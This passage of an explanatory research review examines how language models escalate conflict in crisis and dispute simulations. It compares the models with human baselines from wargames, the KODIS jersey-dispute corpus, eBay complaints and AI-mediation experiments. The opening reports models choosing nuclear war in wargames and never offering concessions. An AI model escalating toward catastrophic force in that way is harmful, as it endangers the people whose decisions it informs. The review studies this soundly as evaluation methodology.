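- GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war most often, in 14% of its games. In both cases, it had chosen a lower level and the simulation randomly raised it to represent an accident.
- Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately, which it did once.

None of the three chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. They de-escalated only by using less force. In the jersey dispute, by contrast, the prompt told models to offer trade-offs, and they made more concessions than people did.

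The goals that a game assigns may explain some of the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI players in a border crisis game set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The players avoided war, even after one side received new nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the game told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have settled the question.

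They also cite Payne's study as finding tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. In Payne's paper, that figure is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and posturing without any use of weapons.

Single decisions are easier to repeat than whole games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios with five possible responses, and varied the country and the wording. The share of responses that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% (ERNIE 4.5) to 23% (GLM-4.7). Gemini 3.1 Pro chose no escalation most often (58%) but also chose nuclear use most often (1.9%), so it could rank as the least or the most escalatory model depending on which rate is used.

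Jensen and colleagues also asked each model every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A ranking based on a single run could easily change on the next.

### Human baselines in crisis simulations

Most of these simulations have no human players, so they can compare escalation between models but not between models and people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) was an early study that compared models with people. In it, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams facing the same crisis.

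The researchers compared how often human experts and models chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts on 16 of them, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. This count treats every action as equally important, so the highest score doesn't necessarily make GPT-3.5, the oldest model, the most human-like. GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels, which matters more than a difference in defence production, for example. With only 48 teams, the comparison may also have missed some real differences.

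The models were more aggressive than the experts on only some actions. In the first of the game's two moves, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. In the second move, the researchers randomly varied whether China tried to escalate or to maintain the status quo, which affected the choices of the experts and all three models. This comparison is the closest the study comes to measuring how players respond to an opponent.

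Lamparth and colleagues found that describing all the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and that the simulated discussions had little real disagreement. The personality adjectives in the jersey dispute had clearer effects on two of the three models, perhaps because each model played one character instead of writing a whole team's discussion.

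A more recent comparison covers newer models but uses students instead of experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices that students had in four simulations from American graduate courses, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% (Grok 4.1) and 54% (Gemini 3) of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%.

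The second-round figures are about what random guessing would produce. Each decision had three to six options, so a random choice would match the students' choice 17% to 33% of the time. But there is no figure for how often two groups of students would agree. If the second round had no obvious best choice, human groups might have disagreed just as much.

Solopova and colleagues also rated the severity of each action on a six-level scale. People and models looked more alike on this scale. Both chose more severe actions in the second round, and the students' choices were neither the mildest nor the most severe. Two players can therefore escalate to a similar degree through different actions, with one imposing economic sanctions and the other holding a military exercise, for example.

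Another baseline is the historical record. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland and compares the models' behaviour with that of real states in territorial disputes between superpowers from 1945 to 2015. Real leaders faced consequences that students and experts in a game do not. But a record of crises leaves out disagreements that governments settled before a crisis began, so it may make people look more prone to escalate than they are.

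### One dialogue under several measures

These measures can rank the same two speakers differently, as in the Claude dialogue with published anger scores. The buyer opens by complaining about the wrong jersey and the seller's "false review". Both then offer to remove their reviews on various conditions. In the eighth message, the seller also calls the buyer's review false, but offers to consider an apology. They eventually agree to remove both reviews, with an apology from the seller and no refund.

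Suppose a coder treats each use of "false review" as an accusation, and therefore a Power move, and everything else as non-competitive. A turn counts as competitive if any part of it is. For the action score, each accusation gets 12 points, the value Rivera and colleagues give to non-violent escalation, and all other moves score zero. The table leaves out the formal offer and acceptance at the end.

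| Measure | Buyer | Seller | More escalatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average anger | 0.65 | 0.64 | Buyer, barely |
| Highest anger | 0.93 | 0.98 | Seller |
| Escalation ratio | 0 of 4 (0%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | Seller |
| Action score | 12 | 12 | Neither |
| Rating of the whole dialogue | Probably +2 | Probably +2 | Neither |

Each speaker made one accusation, so their action scores are equal. Their escalation ratios differ because the buyer's accusation came in the opening message, which is not a reply, while the seller's came in response to a calm request. A judge using the −2 to +2 scale would probably give both speakers +2, since they began with complaints and ended by solving the problem together.

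The measures also give different results when the two speakers are compared with people. The dialogue contains more than twice as much anger as the average human one, but both speakers have lower escalation ratios than people in the same roles (about 14% for buyers and 31% for sellers). Even the difference between the buyer and the seller depends on the coder reading "false" as an accusation. If the coder read it as a claim about the facts, both escalation ratios and both action scores would be zero, while the anger scores would stay the same.

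## What the human data can and cannot show

A model can escalate like a person in three senses. Its average ratio may match the human average. Its dialogues may vary as much as human ones, with some calm and others bitter. Or it may respond in kind to a given message, such as a threat, as often as people would. A model can meet one of these standards and fail the others, and KODIS is much better suited to testing averages than responses to particular messages.

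### Averages, variety and responses

| Claim | Evidence needed | What KODIS offers |
|---|---|---|
| The averages match | Average ratios for each role, under the same rules | Many human dialogues, though the models had extra rules |
| The variety matches | The spread of ratios between speakers, after allowing for chance | One short dispute per person |
| The responses match | Replies from people and models to the same messages | Human transcripts that researchers could replay to a model |

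A model that matches the human average is enough for estimating how often refund disputes turn hostile, but testing a mediator also requires variety among the disputes. A model that escalates after 23% of calm messages in every dialogue matches the human average but never produces an unusually bitter dispute.

It is hard to measure how much people differ in their tendency to escalate when conversations are short. If every person had the same 22.7% chance of escalating after each of five calm messages, their escalation ratios would still have a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. With eleven calm messages, it would be about 13 points, so a model with long dialogues, such as Gemini, could look less varied than people only because its dialogues are longer. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the variance expected from chance before comparing the two groups.

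The human data in KODIS cannot separate a person's temperament from the effect of their partner, because each of the 4,061 participants argued only once. Of these, 3,312 argued in 1,656 human pairs and 749 argued with GPT-4. A seller who threatened a buyer may threaten everyone, or may have been provoked by that particular buyer. Researchers could distinguish these explanations if the same people argued with several partners. They would also learn how consistently a person behaves, which limits how well any model could imitate that person.

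Whether models vary more or less than people may also depend on the measure. In the 2025 study by Kwon and colleagues, the models' anger varied less than people's, but dialogue length varied more for three of the four models than for people. The standard deviation of dialogue length was 3.9 rounds for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.6 for people.

To compare responses, researchers could take a human dialogue up to the point where the seller makes a threat, have a model write the buyer's next message, and repeat this for hundreds of threats, so that the model and the human buyers answer the same messages. This would test only the next reply, because nobody knows how the human seller would have answered the model. Kwon and colleagues' models replied only to copies of themselves, so their data don't allow this comparison.

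### Comparing people with people

Two groups of people would also have different ratios. Researchers need to know the typical size of that difference, often called the noise floor, before they can interpret a gap between people and a model. One way to estimate it is to repeatedly split the human dialogues into random halves and compare their averages.

The regressions that Kwon and colleagues published in 2026 allow a rough estimate of the chance error in the human averages, even without the dialogues. Their coefficients and p-values imply a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) of about 1.3 points for human escalation and 1.7 for human de-escalation. If someone repeated the human study with another 248 similar pairs, there is a 95% chance that the new average would fall within about 3.6 points of the old one for escalation, and within 5 points for de-escalation.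 GPT-4o mini's de-escalation ratio was 3.3 points below the human one, a gap that two groups of people could also show by chance.

The 2025 study used a different floor, the average distance between two individual human dialogues. Individuals differ far more than group averages do. One person may escalate after two of five calm messages and another after none, a difference of 40 percentage points. A model's average could easily be within that distance of the human average and still be clearly wrong, so this floor is unsuitable for judging averages.

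### Testing for a match

With enough data, an ordinary significance test can detect differences too small to matter. For example, Kwon and colleagues measured how far the two speakers' wording converged during a dispute. Human pairs averaged 0.311, and GPT-4.1 differed from them by only 0.004, or about 1%, but the difference was statistically significant. The human personality results, by contrast, were so noisy that a test could have missed even large effects.

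An equivalence test requires evidence that the difference between two groups is small. Before looking at the results, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. The 90% interval corresponds to two tests at the usual 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

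Gemini's escalation ratio was 16.5%, compared with 22.7% for people. Its standard error, estimated in the same way, is about 1.1 points, so:

difference = 16.5 − 22.7 = −6.2 points

standard error of the difference = √(1.3² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.7 points

90% interval = −6.2 ± 1.645 × 1.7, or about −9.0 to −3.4 points

Gemini and people are equivalent within a margin of 10 points but not within 5. The difference between them is significant in an ordinary test (p < .001), which is compatible with both results because a real difference can be small enough to ignore.

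The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the margin, and researchers who choose it after seeing the results can pick one that gives the answer they prefer. The margin should depend on the model's purpose. Human sellers escalated about 16.5 points more than human buyers, so a 10-point margin would be too loose for a study of roles, because it would treat a difference more than half that size as negligible. The same margin might be acceptable for a model used as a practice partner in conflict training.

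These standard errors are approximate because they treat the two speakers in a dialogue as independent and leave out coding errors, which could shift either average by several points. Even so, the human sample seems large enough for useful tests of averages. If Gemini and people had exactly the same escalation ratio, an equivalence test would have about an 80% chance of showing that the two ratios are within 5 points of each other.

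The human average could easily be made more precise. Kwon and colleagues were limited to 248 pairs because they needed personality scores, which the average doesn't require. Coding all 1,656 human pairs would reduce the average's standard error from 1.3 points to about 0.5.

The current data cannot rule out that Gemini is much less responsive to its partner than people are. Responsiveness was about 12 points for people and 10 for Gemini, and the 90% interval for the difference (people minus Gemini) runs from roughly −5 to +9 points. A model that ignored its partner completely would be only about 12 points below people.

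### One jersey and two strangers

Even if model dialogues matched KODIS perfectly, they would only match conversations between people playing a game. Hale and colleagues caution against generalising from a single artificial scenario, in which participants are paid and anonymous and face no real consequences. Unlike many real disputants, the participants also have no shared past. Someone who has to work with the other person next week might hold back a threat, or might bring years of resentment to the conversation, so it is unclear whether role-play makes people more or less hostile.

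Anonymity probably makes people less restrained, but it is common in real disputes between online buyers and sellers. KODIS may therefore represent such disputes better than it represents quarrels between colleagues or neighbours.

About two-thirds of the participants are also from the United States or the United Kingdom, so they are less varied than the number of countries suggests. Hale and colleagues used American disputes to build an equation that predicts participants' satisfaction from the emotions they expressed. It explained about 24% of the variation in other American disputes, but only 5% in disputes between South Africans. Emotions may relate to satisfaction differently in the two countries, or GPT-4o may have mislabeled the emotions in the South Africans' messages. Either way, a language model that matches the KODIS average may not match people outside the United States and the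 United Kingdom.

Role-play has some advantages over real disputes. Every buyer has the same grievance, whereas in real life an angrier complaint may just mean that the seller behaved worse. Researchers also get the complete conversation and each side's private priorities, which they could rarely get from a real dispute. The bonus gives participants some reason to take the task seriously.

KODIS also reproduced the anger spirals described in earlier research, which suggests that people's reactions in the game partly resemble real ones. But the designers wrote the scenario to provoke anger, so the result is weak evidence of how common such spirals are. The human escalation ratio of 22.7% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the general rate for disputes. Comparisons between people and models in the same scenario, or between human sellers and human buyers, are safer.

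### Evidence from real disputes

Friedman and colleagues avoided the problems of role-play by studying complaints between eBay users. Users could file a complaint through SquareTrade, a company that handled online disputes, and pay $15 for a mediator if they could not settle on their own. The researchers started with 681 cases in which someone had requested a mediator. They removed cases that involved no real dispute (such as ratings entered by mistake), cases in which the other party never replied, and a few with unclear outcomes. The remaining 355 disputes involved an average of about $500, and 42% ended in a settlement.

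About 82% of KODIS disputes ended in agreement, but this does not show that role-players are too agreeable. The eBay cases reached a mediator only after direct negotiation had failed, so the easier disputes had already dropped out.

Friedman and colleagues measured anger as the percentage of angry words, such as "hate" and "pissed", in each side's opening statement. The person who filed the complaint wrote first, and the respondent read that statement before replying. The two scores correlated at 0.49. The two sides' willingness to resolve the dispute was also correlated, but much more weakly (0.16). A bad enough transaction could make both sides angry without either provoking the other, but the link between their anger remained after the researchers accounted for the money at stake, the respondent's reputation and whether feedback was part of the dispute.

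Anger was only weakly related to settlement overall (a correlation of −0.11 for the complainant's anger), because its effect depended on the respondent's reputation. For a respondent with no negative or neutral ratings, the published equation implies that each additional percentage point of angry words in the complaint cut the odds of a settlement by about 60%. The estimated effect disappears at about 8 negative or neutral ratings for every 100 positive ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that people with poor reputations have more to lose from a failed dispute, but acknowledge that such people may settle because they know they were partly to blame.

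Every seller in the KODIS jersey dispute has a near-spotless reputation. On eBay, anger reduced the chance of settlement most when the respondent had a good reputation, which fits the pattern among KODIS sellers. But KODIS cannot show how sellers behave when another bad review would seriously hurt them. A model could closely match the human sellers in KODIS and still respond to threats quite differently from a seller in that position.

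*Sticks and Stones* (Brett, Olekalns and colleagues, 2007) also analysed online disputes. According to Hale and Gratch, it found that disputes were less likely to be resolved when one side used negative emotions to attack the other's face, meaning the image a person wants others to have of them.

The eBay records cannot replace KODIS as a source of escalation ratios, because Friedman and colleagues analysed one statement from each side and SquareTrade stopped direct communication on its site once the mediator was involved. The study supports the idea that anger provokes anger in real disputes, but it provides no real-world figure to compare with the 22.7%.

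### Why two copies of a model are not enough

A model's behaviour against its own copy may not carry over to other partners. Suppose a model replies competitively to 10% of calm messages and 50% of competitive ones. In the long run, its share of competitive messages depends on its partner's:

model's share = 0.10 + 0.40 × partner's share

The model would be competitive in about 17% of its messages when talking to a copy of itself. If its partner instead replied competitively to 40% of calm messages and 60% of competitive ones, the model's share would rise to about 28%, even though its own tendencies had not changed.

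Escalation and de-escalation ratios avoid part of this problem because they separate replies to calm messages from replies to competitive ones. But the competitive messages may still differ between models and humans. Claude de-escalated after 98% of competitive turns, but Claude had also written all of those turns. Staying calm is probably easier when a seller calls a review "false" than when one writes "You are a liar and a thief!", as a human seller did in KODIS.

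A better design would have people and models each argue with both kinds of partner. Some of the necessary conversations already exist:

| Speaker | Replying to a person | Replying to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1,656 human pairs in KODIS | 749 people against GPT-4 in KODIS, and 164 sellers against GPT-4o in Hale and Gratch's experiment |
| Model | GPT-4 and GPT-4o in those same conversations | GPT-4o mini, Claude and Gemini, each against itself |

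Comparing people and models that face the same kind of partner shows how they differ as speakers. To measure how much the partner matters, we need to compare the same speaker's replies to people and to models. These data do not yet allow this for a model, because GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are different models and cannot be treated as one speaker.

The KODIS conversations with GPT-4 could support the first comparison. Kwon and colleagues left them out, but researchers could code them and compare GPT-4's replies with those of people in the same role, since both were arguing with people. They could also compare the people who argued with GPT-4 with those who argued with another person. After the dispute, participants answered a questionnaire about whether they thought their partner was a person or an AI, so researchers could check whether those who suspected an AI behaved differently.

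The comparison would need some care because participants in KODIS were not randomly assigned to GPT-4. Based on the corpus's counts by country, about 22% of American participants were paired with GPT-4, but only 4% of Canadians were. Comparing people within the same country would help. Researchers would also have to account for speaking order, since GPT-4 always wrote first.

### Human sellers against a model buyer

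Hale and Gratch had 164 people in the United States play the seller against a GPT-4o buyer. They randomly assigned the sellers to a dispute with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The human mediators were online participants who read a page of instructions, and the AI received the same text. After each message, GPT-5 mini rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the score was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message to both sides. The mediators could see what each side cared about most.

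More than half of the disputes ended in an impasse:

| Mediator | Disputes | Impasses |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Novice human | 50 | 58% |

The rate without a mediator was 54%, three times the 18% in KODIS. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% interval for the 54% runs from about 42% to 66%. Money does not explain it either, because walking away paid no bonus in this experiment and $0.70 in KODIS. GPT-4o may have been a more stubborn or irritating buyer than most people, but the difference could also have arisen because the buyer had the same priorities every time or because all the sellers were American. A group of human buyers in the same experiment would have shown how much of the increase came from the model.

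Hale and Gratch question how far disputes between people and AI can represent disputes between people, but their experiment doesn't depend entirely on that resemblance. Negotiation researchers often use a scripted or simulated opponent so that every participant faces similar behaviour. As long as the GPT-4o buyer behaved consistently, the comparison between mediators is fair, even if no human buyer would have argued that way. The results may still not carry over to human buyers.

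The differences in impasse rates between the three groups could easily be due to chance (p = .53). If the true rates were 47% with an AI mediator and 58% with a human one, the experiment would have needed about 340 disputes in each group to have an 80% probability of detecting the difference.

The results for emotion were clearer. Hale and Gratch had GPT-4.1 rate the sellers' messages for anger, fear and sadness, then added the three ratings together. The average total fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 afterwards, but did not change significantly after the human mediators' messages. Mediators tend to step in when people are upset, and people often calm down anyway. To allow for this, the researchers had GPT-5 mini mark where it would have intervened in disputes that had no mediator, and found no significant fall after those points.

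This result depends on how well GPT-4.1 recognises emotions. Its ratings of 50 messages correlated with human ratings at 0.58 for anger, but only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. For anger alone, the difference between the groups was not quite significant (p = .07). The AI mediator probably calmed the sellers somewhat, but the evidence is weaker than the combined score suggests.

The AI mediators suggested a trade-off at 38% of their opportunities, compared with 7% for human mediators. For example, one AI mediator proposed that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and that both sides post neutral updates to their reviews. When the two sides had very different priorities, and so more to gain from a trade, they tended to score more points in total with an AI mediator than with a human one, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .056).

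Earlier studies suggested a larger advantage for AI mediators, but their evidence was less direct. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 71 of 106 people preferred a message from GPT-4 to one from a novice human mediator. The messages were hypothetical interventions in existing KODIS dialogues, so the comparison could not show whether the disputants would have listened. The same paper covers 98 new disputes with a human buyer, seller and mediator. Outcomes were better when the mediator behaved more as GPT-4o would have, but these mediators may also have had easier disputes or more skill. The later experiment assigned mediators at random, but its estimate of the AI's effect on impasses was too uncertain to establish any benefit.

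Neither mediation study measured escalation ratios, but researchers could calculate them from the transcripts. The 59 disputes without a mediator would show how often people escalate against GPT-4o and how often it escalates against them. Repeating the experiment with human buyers, given the same priorities and instructions, would show whether the sellers treat a model differently from a person. Repeating it with GPT-4o in both roles would show whether the model treats itself differently from a person.
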